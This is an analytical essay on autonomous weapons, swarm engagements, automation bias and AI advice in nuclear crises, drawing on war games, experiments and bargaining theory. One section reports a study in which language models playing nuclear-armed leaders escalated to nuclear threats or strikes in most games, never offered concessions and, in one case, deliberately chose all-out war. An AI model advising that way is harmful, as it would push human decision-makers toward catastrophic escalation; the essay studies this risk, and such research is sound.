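An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have used something close to this for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, is a last defence against incoming missiles. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, explains that its crew can set it to fire by itself, because a missile could hit the ship before a sailor approved the shot.

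Altmann and Sauer (2017) distinguish automatic defences from autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to a committee that campaigns for arms control of military robots. In their account, an automatic defence stays in one place or rides on a ship or trailer, repeats a pre-programmed action, and fires at objects such as missiles and shells. An autonomous weapon would move through open, changing surroundings for a long time after activation, and it could attack vehicles, buildings or people.

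The American CAPTOR mine lies underwater until it detects the sound of an enemy vessel and then releases a torpedo. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar that switches on. Both fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, so when Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that such weapons were "not yet operational", they must have meant something more capable. For crisis stability, it matters most whether a weapon can roam and meet an enemy weapon that reacts to it, which a mine can't do.

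The war in Ukraine has increased the use of autonomous functions in weapons. By 2025 both sides were flying attack drones whose software steers the last stretch to the target after jamming cuts the radio link, though a person normally picks the target first. Ukrainian units had also begun to fly small groups of drones, often only three, that divide up an attack among themselves after a person chooses the location. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, searches for and selects targets by itself. If so, the V2U meets all the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon, but there is little independent evidence of how well it works.

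There is no public evidence of two large swarms fighting each other without human control. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judged that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from fielding, and that optimists often underestimate the difficulties. The argument below is therefore mostly about weapons that militaries are still developing.

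### Fighting that nobody ordered

Altmann and Sauer's main argument has four steps:

1. Speed is an advantage in combat, so militaries have a reason to take people out of the decision to fire.
2. In a severe crisis, opposing swarms close to each other would have to react to signs of attack within a split second, or risk destruction before they could respond.
3. Nobody can test beforehand how two hostile swarms will interact.
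4. A false sign of attack could therefore start fighting that nobody ordered, or push existing fighting to a higher level.

Sunlight that software mistakes for a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could each be a false sign of attack. The argument covers only confrontations in which both sides have autonomous weapons.

The Phalanx shows that the need for speed has already taken people out of some decisions in missile defence. Attacking weapons are under less pressure to act fast. A drone sent to hit a bridge gains little by saving three seconds, and in Ukraine jamming has probably done more than speed to encourage autonomy, because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when jammed. But nobody can call back a drone that is flying without a link, so people may end up with similarly little control.

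Competition adds to the pressure to delegate decisions to machines. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would let machines decide only where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) describes how limited attention, bureaucracy, political oversight and the legal duty to tell military targets from civilian ones usually slow the use of force. These delays can be a disadvantage in battle, but they also give people a chance to notice a mistake.

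### Strike time

Whether two swarms need to react in a split second depends on how far apart they are. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud called the time a weapon needs to reach the nearest enemy the "characteristic strike time". He imagined oceans and near-Earth space full of small opposing machines, and expected the strike time to fall as each side added more.

Suppose 1,000 enemy drones are scattered at random over 100 square kilometres of sea. The nearest one is about 160 metres away on average, and a drone flying at 40 metres per second needs four seconds to reach it. With 16,000 enemy drones, the average distance falls to 40 metres and the strike time to one second. Swarms this dense do not exist today, but a fast missile fired from a kilometre away gives the same strike time with far fewer weapons.

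Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 drones in the same area, each within one second of a different enemy drone. Each drone's weapons destroy their target nine times out of ten. A fires first. B's software takes 0.1 second to react, and a human commander takes a minute.

| How A attacks | When B's drones fire back | B's losses | A's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 100 drones | 0.1 second after the first hits | 90 | 819 |
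| With all 1,000 at once | 0.1 second after the first hits | 900 | 90 |
| With all 1,000 at once, then again every second | When a person decides, after a minute | Practically all | None |
| With all 1,000 at once | 0.1 second after detecting the launch | 900 | 900 |

If side A attacks side B with only 100 drones, the attack goes badly for A because the first hits alert B's remaining 910 drones. If A attacks everywhere at once, only 100 of B's drones survive to respond. This is why Gubrud thought that intermingled forces favour the side that launches a coordinated surprise attack. A human commander on B's side cannot influence the outcome, because A's strike takes one second and A can repeat it dozens of times before the commander decides.

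The last row shows how B can remove A's advantage. If B's drones fire as soon as they detect a launch, their shots are on the way before A's arrive, and A gains nothing by striking first. This is launch on warning on a small scale, with the same risk from false alarms, and it works only while the reaction time is shorter than the strike time. If the strike time fell below 0.1 second, as it might between lasers in orbit, even automatic retaliation would come too late. Gubrud pointed out that warnings within a force can't travel faster than light, and that processing adds further delay.

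Governments have some choice about whether to get into a situation that requires a split-second reaction. From ten kilometres away, the same drone would need over four minutes to reach its target, and a person could make the decision. The drones that Altmann and Sauer describe are meant to be cheap and disposable, so there is less pressure to use them before they are destroyed than there is with missiles in a silo. A commander might accept the loss of a swarm and decide afterwards what to do. That is harder if the swarm protects an aircraft carrier, or if losing it would leave the country unable to defend itself.

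### Two sets of rules that nobody has tried together

Each military can test its weapons against a simulated enemy, but it doesn't have the real enemy's software. Leys adds that experience may not help much. Both sides will keep replacing their systems, so what they learn from one encounter may not apply to the next generation.

A harmless case from business shows how much can depend on the way automated systems interact. In April 2011 two sellers on Amazon offered the same out-of-print biology textbook, and each used a program to set its price. One program set its price at about 0.998 times the other seller's, to undercut it slightly. The other set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's. Each rule was reasonable alone, but together they multiplied the price by almost 1.27 in every round. At that rate a 50-dollar book passes 20 million dollars after 55 rounds. The price reached 23.7 million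 dollars before one of the sellers noticed.

Return fire could follow the same pattern. Suppose A's software fires 1.5 shots for every shot it detects, and B's fires 0.8. The product is 1.2, so the fighting grows, even though B fires fewer shots than it receives. If B lowers its figure to 0.6, the product is 0.9 and the fighting dies out. B can do this without A's consent, and needs only a rough estimate of how strongly A's software responds.

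Experts reached a similar conclusion in a tabletop game about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran the game with the Hoover Institution. According to Breaking Defense (2024), a defence news site, the experts thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China rejected the rules, or agreed to them and then broke them.

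If B shows restraint and A's attack turns out to be deliberate, B will lose more drones. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy, and that autonomous weapons will therefore always be somewhat unpredictable. As an example he cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In games against itself, it used strategies that experts described as "from an alternate dimension". But AlphaGo still followed the rules of Go, and a weapon could likewise manoeuvre in ways that nobody expects while obeying a fixed limit on opening fire. An enemy that discovered the limit could exploit it to get an unopposed first shot, so each military would have to decide how many drones it was willing to risk.

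The number of weapons matters as well as the rules they follow. Suppose the sensors on each drone give a false sign of attack only once in a million hours. A thousand drones on station for 60 days accumulate 1.44 million hours, so the chance of at least one false sign is about 76 per cent. If a single drone's alarm could make the whole swarm fire, even sensors this reliable would not be good enough. A second drone could check the alarm, but sunlight on the water might fool both.

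During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, automatic American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Leys links these incidents to operators who had learned to trust the software when there was little time to check it. Because the countries involved were allies, the deaths led to investigations rather than retaliation. Had they been enemies in a crisis, the first response might have come from another automatic weapon.

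### The flash crash

Altmann and Sauer's main evidence that algorithms can run out of control together is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon American share prices plunged within minutes, and at one point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day. It recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

The official investigation traced the crash to an interaction between programs. A large investor was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the level of share prices. The program sold at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

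Then a safeguard at the futures exchange automatically stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and began to rise. The fall was too small to trip the larger circuit breakers, which halt the whole stock market. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares.

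None of these remedies is available to hostile states. An exchange can stop every trader at once, so nobody loses by stopping. Altmann and Sauer observe that this depends on an authority that can enforce shared rules, and no such authority exists above governments. If one side's swarm stopped firing for five seconds in the earlier example, the other could repeat its strike five times. Nor can states reverse the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

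In another respect, the flash crash analogy overstates the danger. Trading programs can keep trading the same contracts almost indefinitely, but drones run out of ammunition and fuel. Two swarms might destroy each other in a few minutes, leaving nothing to continue the fight. It would grow into a larger war only if someone sent in ships, aircraft or missiles that people still command. The flash crash therefore makes it plausible that a clash could start without anyone ordering it, but it is much weaker evidence that a war could.

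The clash could still lead to war because of what leaders concluded from it. A government that had just lost a swarm would not know whether the enemy had ordered the attack. Its estimate of p, the probability that the other side is attacking, would jump, and so would the enemy's.

### What the war games found

The best-known attempt to play out such a crisis is a war game that Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues at RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, as Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. She and her colleagues wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

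In this game, the speed of the autonomous systems at least partly caused escalation that the players had not intended. The designers had speculated that people might not care much if robots destroyed each other, but the fighting went on to kill people, and Wong says the game was different after that.

To signal resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had. This resembles what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, in which a government frightens its opponent by giving up some of its own control. If real governments did the same, they would deliberately remove people from the decision at the most dangerous point in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer's argument relies on the military value of speed and doesn't include this motive.

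A RAND study concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020), by Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, gives an example. If a government reduced its attacks to make room for negotiations, an opponent's software programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could respond by attacking harder.

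The game is weak evidence about how often any of this would happen. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended further games with other scenarios. The weapons were imaginary, so their speed and behaviour depended on what the designers and players assumed. No comparison group played the same crisis without autonomous weapons.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, used a stricter method in early 2023. *Algorithmic Stability*, its paper on the work, describes crisis games run as a randomized trial that varied what players knew about a rival's level of AI. This had no observable effect on their strategy, and they combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools in much the same way. The result counts against the idea that a rival's AI alone will panic a government, but the trial did not test what happens when two sets of autonomous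 weapons interact.

### The temptation to attack on purpose

Altmann and Sauer also argue that uncrewed swarms will tempt governments to attack deliberately, even if the machines work as intended. An attack with drones puts no soldiers at risk, which makes it politically easier, particularly in a democracy. Drones are also cheap, and a swarm is hard to stop because it can come from many directions at once.

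Altmann and Sauer accept that none of these is new, and that a low price does not by itself make a weapon's use more likely, but the combination concerns them. In 2016 the US military demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones, which fighter aircraft can release in flight. A drone of this size can carry only a few hundred grams, but that may be enough to kill a leader or damage an antenna, sensor or air intake. Altmann and Sauer therefore worry about attacks on nuclear forces and their command systems. Even if nobody expected such an attack to succeed completely, the possibility would make nuclear rivals more nervous.

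The argument seems stronger for attacks on weak countries than for attacks on nuclear powers. In the simple model of first strikes, the attacker's expected loss, L1, comes mainly from the enemy's retaliation. Saving a few hundred pilots hardly reduces L1 when retaliation could kill millions. Against a country that cannot retaliate, the attacker's casualties may be its largest loss, and avoiding them could change its decision.

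Swarms may also be less effective than assumed above. In a war game on underwater drones around Taiwan, the Atlantic Council found them promising for surveillance and swarming attacks in narrow passages, but vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. Overall, it judged that they would be useful in large numbers but not decisive.

Laird describes a more plausible route to nuclear danger in a scenario set in the Baltic around 2030. NATO uses swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow could mistake a conventional operation for the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal. This could happen even if the swarms were neither cheap nor especially tempting to use, as long as they were effective.

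### Cautious militaries and expendable drones

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, examined these dangers in "When Speed Kills" (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2019). A talk on the same subject, summarized in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, focused on how autonomous weapons speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield decisions. Horowitz accepted that a state afraid of losing at machine speed might strike first, but he thought the loss of control would also make militaries cautious. Commanders want predictable weapons and have little use for one that might hit its own side or start an unwanted war.

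Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the risk of high-speed friendly fire gives militaries a reason to keep people involved. The Belfer Center expects senior American officials to limit autonomous weapons in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because advanced AI models are opaque. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as knowledge and experience grow.

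However, the Phalanx and the Patriot show that militaries will accept the risk of a mistake when they think the alternative is losing a ship or a base. They would therefore be least cautious when they most feared an attack. Horowitz's reply gives a good reason to expect slow and selective adoption in peacetime, but it's less reassuring about a severe crisis, when officers could switch existing weapons to a more autonomous setting within minutes.

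Another reply is that losing a drone does not oblige a government to retaliate, whereas losing a crew might. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The RAND game also became much more heated once people died in the scenario.

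Governments may shoot at drones more readily because nobody is on board. After Iran shot down an American drone, an Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft flying nearby. If clashes became five times as frequent and each was a tenth as likely to escalate, the total risk of escalation would halve. If they became ten times as frequent and each was a fifth as likely to escalate, it would double. Nobody has measured how autonomous weapons change the frequency of clashes or the chance that each one escalates.

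The restraint in 2019 also depended on having time. Trump had most of a day between the loss of the drone and his decision to cancel the strikes, and no American weapon fired back in the meantime. If both sides had deployed swarms programmed to return fire, he would have learned of the first loss only after the exchange was over, and perhaps after it had killed someone.

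## AI advice to leaders under time pressure

A president who alone can order a nuclear strike still depends on his staff, and increasingly on their software, for almost everything he knows about a crisis. Software can therefore influence his decision without any authority to launch, by affecting which reports reach him, which he sees first and which responses his staff offer.

### How advice shapes a choice

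A program that searches intelligence for signs of an attack forwards whatever scores above a cutoff that somebody must set in advance. Israel's use of Lavender, a program that searched databases for suspected combatants in Gaza, shows how much can depend on that cutoff. Early press accounts said that officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that those accounts were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, people made the most important decision when they agreed on that level, before the program produced any names.

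How reports are ranked matters more when a leader has less time. In Blair's reconstruction of a missile alarm, the president has about seven minutes to decide. If his advisers can discuss one report a minute, he hears seven. He would not hear a report that the enemy's missile units are on a scheduled exercise if it were ranked twelfth.

Drafted options can narrow the choice further. If the staff present a small strike, a larger one and a full one, the president can refuse all three, but he must think of an alternative himself in the minutes that remain.

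Governments usually respond to such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine proposes. Whether that person can correct a mistake depends on how much time there is. Suppose an assessment rests on 40 findings, one of them wrong, and the staff can check one finding a minute. A human formally makes the decision however long they have, but the staff have a 17.5 per cent chance of finding the error in seven minutes and would be sure to find it in forty.

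Militaries buy this software largely because it saves time and staff. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting system called Maven with twenty people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the team performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. The larger staff was slow, but it had more people who might have noticed an error.

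### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. People make errors of omission when they miss something because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgment.

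The best experiment on automation bias in a security setting is reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each person judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, with ten seconds for the easier ones and seven for the harder ones. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and the researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

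Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice, but this figure understates the advice's influence. There were only two possible answers, so if the advice was right half the time, it must have matched the participant's first answer in about half the rounds. If participants almost never abandoned an answer that the advice supported, they switched in nearly half of the rounds in which it contradicted them.

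They had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice. A commander who sees the machine's conclusion first has no earlier judgment to defend, so the effect on him might well be larger.

Participants changed their answers more often for the human analyst than for the AI algorithm when the adviser was supposedly well tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. Those least familiar with AI changed their answers 19 per cent of the time on the algorithm's advice, compared with 29 per cent for those with some familiarity and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

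People who were better at the task were also less likely to change their answers after advice from the algorithm. Those who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. People switched more often in harder rounds, by three or four percentage points. But those rounds both gave them less time and obscured the aircraft more heavily, so we cannot tell how much of the increase came from time pressure.

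The experiment measured how much advice changed people's answers. Some of those changes were corrections, so this is not quite a measure of bias. The participants were also civilians with nothing at stake. To learn more about soldiers, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was closer to what its reliability justified.

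Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this result, though they accept that they cannot prove it. Timing could also explain it, because the public survey was finished by the middle of 2023 and the cadets had about two more years to get used to chatbots and their mistakes. The finding applies to young people whose course includes training with AI, and a president may have had no such training.

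### Periods of over-trust and under-trust

Horowitz has since argued, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that people over-trust a technology early on, when enthusiasm exceeds performance. Accidents and disappointments then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, he says, their trust eventually matches what it can do.

For a nuclear power, these periods bring different dangers. Leaders who over-trust AI might leave missile warning to an algorithm, or take risks in a crisis because they believe AI surveillance has found all the enemy's forces. Leaders who under-trust it might ignore a good system when it correctly identifies a false alarm. Horowitz's example of under-trust is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better designs were already mature. He adds that a little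 under-trust may help in missile warning because it keeps people checking.

Horowitz acknowledges that the sequence is an idealization, and some technologies skip the early enthusiasm. The last period in the sequence may also be very hard to reach in nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a system by seeing it succeed and fail many times, and nobody has seen how a warning system performs in a real nuclear attack.

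A long record of success can make operators less likely to catch an AI system's mistakes. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and her colleagues in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people who had no aid. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The operators of a warning program that has been right for ten years could therefore be poorly prepared for its first serious mistake.

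### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The experiments on automation bias suggest that leaders in a hurry may follow a machine's advice, but they don't show what a machine would advise in a nuclear crisis. Kenneth Payne of King's College London looked for evidence in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by having language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

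In each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a scale of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Once a side's actions reached the nuclear level, each action carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the scale. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

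| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen. Gemini reached it once, by deliberate choice.

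In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the figure seems to include threats. Two of the six options at or above that level, the "Strategic Nuclear Threat" and the "Final Nuclear Warning", involve no explosion. In one game Claude chose the strategic threat on the grounds that it stayed "below actual nuclear use". The share of games in which a weapon went off may therefore be lower than 95 per cent, though still high.

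No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

The most worrying result for crisis advice is the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited", and an accident turned them into all-out war.

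The number of games is small. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins would still split this unevenly between the two kinds of game about 6 per cent of the time. Chance is much less likely to explain its escalation, since a split of one in six against eight in eight would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. But the games with deadlines also had different plots, including a feared first strike and a threat to overthrow the government, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

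Even so, a government that tested such a model only in exercises without a deadline could conclude that the model would recommend restraint. The model's advice might be very different in a real crisis, when leaders had only minutes to decide.

### What the game rewarded

The rules of Payne's game alone could have produced much of the escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed military forces, but the victory conditions did not count dead civilians or ruined cities. All-out nuclear war ended the game regardless of territory only if both sides chose it in the same turn. All three models could see the territorial balance, and a model that followed it had good reason to escalate and almost none to make concessions.

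The instructions also encouraged escalation. In the alliance scenario, they told the model that backing down would lead one ally after another to defect. In the first-strike scenario, they said that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, that hesitation meant annihilation, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini's only deliberate all-out war took place in that scenario. A human player who took these instructions seriously might have done the same.

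A related objection is that the Cold War setting primed the models. Payne replies that they behaved very differently under identical conditions. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting that they might use nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the models differ. But it does not show how much of the general willingness to use nuclear weapons came from the models and how much from the game, because no people played under the same rules.

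The scoring also affects what counts as good advice. Payne calls GPT-5.2 "pathologically passive" in games without a deadline because it did little in response to losing territory. A real president might accept a slow loss of disputed territory if it avoided a nuclear war.

Two studies from 2024 raised similar concerns about older models. Payne reports that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate when they played simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The comparison with people makes it less likely that the rules of the game alone explain the models' aggression, but the models tested are now well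 out of date.

In all three studies the models made the decisions themselves. None tested a person deciding with a model's advice, which is how a government would most likely use one. A leader might reject an aggressive recommendation, or might follow it as readily as participants in the aircraft survey followed the recommendations they received. The models never chose concessions, which would matter most if a government used a model to draft options, because a president with seven minutes to decide might not notice that concessions were missing from the list.

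### How AI advice could help

There is also a good case that AI would improve decisions in a crisis. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes in war, and that software might prevent some of these mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information.

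Horowitz also argues that identifying a launch sooner could help leaders think more deliberately and recognize a false alarm, provided they are allowed to use the minutes saved.

AI could also give leaders more options. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers took days to move from favouring an air strike towards favouring a blockade. A language model can list twenty responses in under a minute, including some that a frightened staff would not think of, and it can argue against whichever one the advisers prefer. A president would not have time to read all twenty, but his staff could instruct the model to always include options for waiting and for conceding.

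Payne's games give some support to this more hopeful view. In the first-strike scenario, Claude noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for preparations to attack, and it de-escalated despite instructions urging the opposite. In a different game, it recognized that it was in a dangerous spiral but still ordered several nuclear strikes. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast that no strike would come. In the last two cases, the analysis was better than the decision that followed, so a leader might get more from a model that lists dangers and possible misreadings than from one that recommends a move.

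### AI in nuclear command systems

Public statements suggest nuclear commanders have so far been cautious about AI. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Department of Defense promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. But the promise only requires that a person take part, so software could still filter and rank what that person sees.

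In 2026 War on the Rocks asked Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, how far the Pentagon had integrated AI into nuclear systems. They said this integration was "taking a back seat", although some work continued, such as using AI for the cybersecurity of the nuclear command system. The department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for analysis and planning in the war against Iran.

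Much less is known about other nuclear powers. China and Russia are experimenting with AI advice in their military command structures, according to Kahn and colleagues, though China has joined the United States in declaring that humans must control nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks there is barely any evidence yet about how militaries will combine AI with their nuclear systems.

AI would still influence nuclear decisions even if it were kept out of the nuclear command system. A president who has to judge whether a rival is about to attack would rely heavily on intelligence analysis, where the Pentagon already uses AI. If that software wrongly reported that the rival was moving its missile launchers out of their bases, the president's estimate of p, the probability of an attack, would rise.

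## Secret, untested and not-yet-built arsenals

A government may know where a rival's forces are without knowing what they can do. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud expected future arsenals to be secret, untested and even "virtual" (not yet built). These conditions often occur together, but they lead to different mistakes.

A secret weapon is unknown to the rival, who therefore underestimates the owner, while the owner may judge its own strength correctly. An untested weapon may be known to everybody but has never been used in war, so neither side can be sure how well it will work, and their guesses may differ. A virtual arsenal is only the capacity to build weapons quickly. Both sides may know about every factory and still not know who would have more weapons in a month, because that depends on who starts building first.

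The American F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983. It remained secret until the Pentagon acknowledged it in 1988, and untested in combat until it flew over Panama in 1989.

Secrecy can also mislead a weapon's owner. Before the Second World War, the US Navy kept its magnetic torpedo exploder so secret that crews hardly trained with it, and the navy ran very few live tests. In combat, many torpedoes exploded too early or failed to explode, and the navy needed almost two years to correct all the faults. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon nobody practises with may underperform or not work at all. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, add that so few officials know about the most secret American programs that players in classified war games often have to take a weapon's performance on trust. One American war gamer called such weapons "magic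 pixie dust". In a crisis, a president could therefore rely on a weapon that few of his advisers know about.

### When both sides expect to win

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two governments sometimes fail to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One of his answers is that they have private information about their strength and reasons to hide or misrepresent it.

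Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 5 worth of damage to each. If both put A's chance of winning at 50 per cent, each expects 45 from a war, and they can agree on any split that gives both more than that. But suppose each privately puts its own chance of winning at 60 per cent. Each then expects 60 − 5 = 55 from a war and will not accept less, so they cannot agree on a split, because together they demand 110 and there is only 100 to divide.

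If A expects to win with probability a, B expects to win with probability b, and the war would cost them cA and cB as shares of the prize, a settlement that both prefer to war exists only when

cA + cB > a + b − 1.

The right-hand side measures how far the two estimates together exceed what is possible. It is 0.2 in the example, but the costs add up to only 0.1. If the war cost each side 15 instead of 5, the costs would add up to 0.3, and A and B could agree on any split that gives each side between 45 and 55.

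Hidden weapons can produce such estimates. Suppose the known forces are evenly matched, but A has a secret jammer and B has a secret drone, each of which adds ten percentage points to its owner's chance of winning. Each side counts only its own secret weapon and puts its chance at 60 per cent. The true figure is 50, because the two weapons cancel out. If A reveals its jammer and B finds a countermeasure, A's estimate falls to 50 per cent and it will settle for 45. B still demands 55. These demands are just compatible, so the two sides can avoid a war, but A has to accept ten less than it was holding out for. It therefore has a reason to keep the jammer secret.

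A rational government should suspect that its rival has secrets too. If A knew that rivals usually hide about ten points' worth of strength, it would lower its estimate to 50 per cent. If B did the same, the disagreement would disappear. Hidden weapons therefore lead to war mainly when governments underestimate how much their rivals are hiding. This mistake is easier to make when weapons change quickly, because past experience is then a poor guide to what a rival may have built.

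Untested weapons can also make both sides too optimistic because analysts in two countries may have the same facts about a new weapon and still disagree about what it will do in battle. Exchanging secrets would not settle such disagreements, which Fearon attributes to bounded rationality, people's limited ability to work through complicated problems.

Fearon's example of a disagreement about strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately, so the two sides' estimates added up to well over 100 per cent. Japan had good intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. If Japan could have convinced the Russians of its strength, they might have made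 the concessions it wanted. But the Russians had no reason to believe a simple announcement, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to succeed.

Fearon conceded that nobody had yet worked out the theory behind this kind of concealment. Meirowitz and Sartori supplied part of it in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008). In their models, two states start with no secrets from each other and invest in arms before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much it has built, even though this creates a risk of war. If both were expected to build a fixed amount and then settle peacefully, either could save money by secretly building less, since nobody would check. But once a state is likely to have cut back, its rival may gain by secretly building more and making harsher demands.

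Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that leaders have often found easy and convincing ways to show their strength. In 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria to make Russia accept his terms. But Lindsey argues that both strong and weak states may conceal their strength even when they could show it credibly and with no effort, because a rival that knows what it faces can plan for it.

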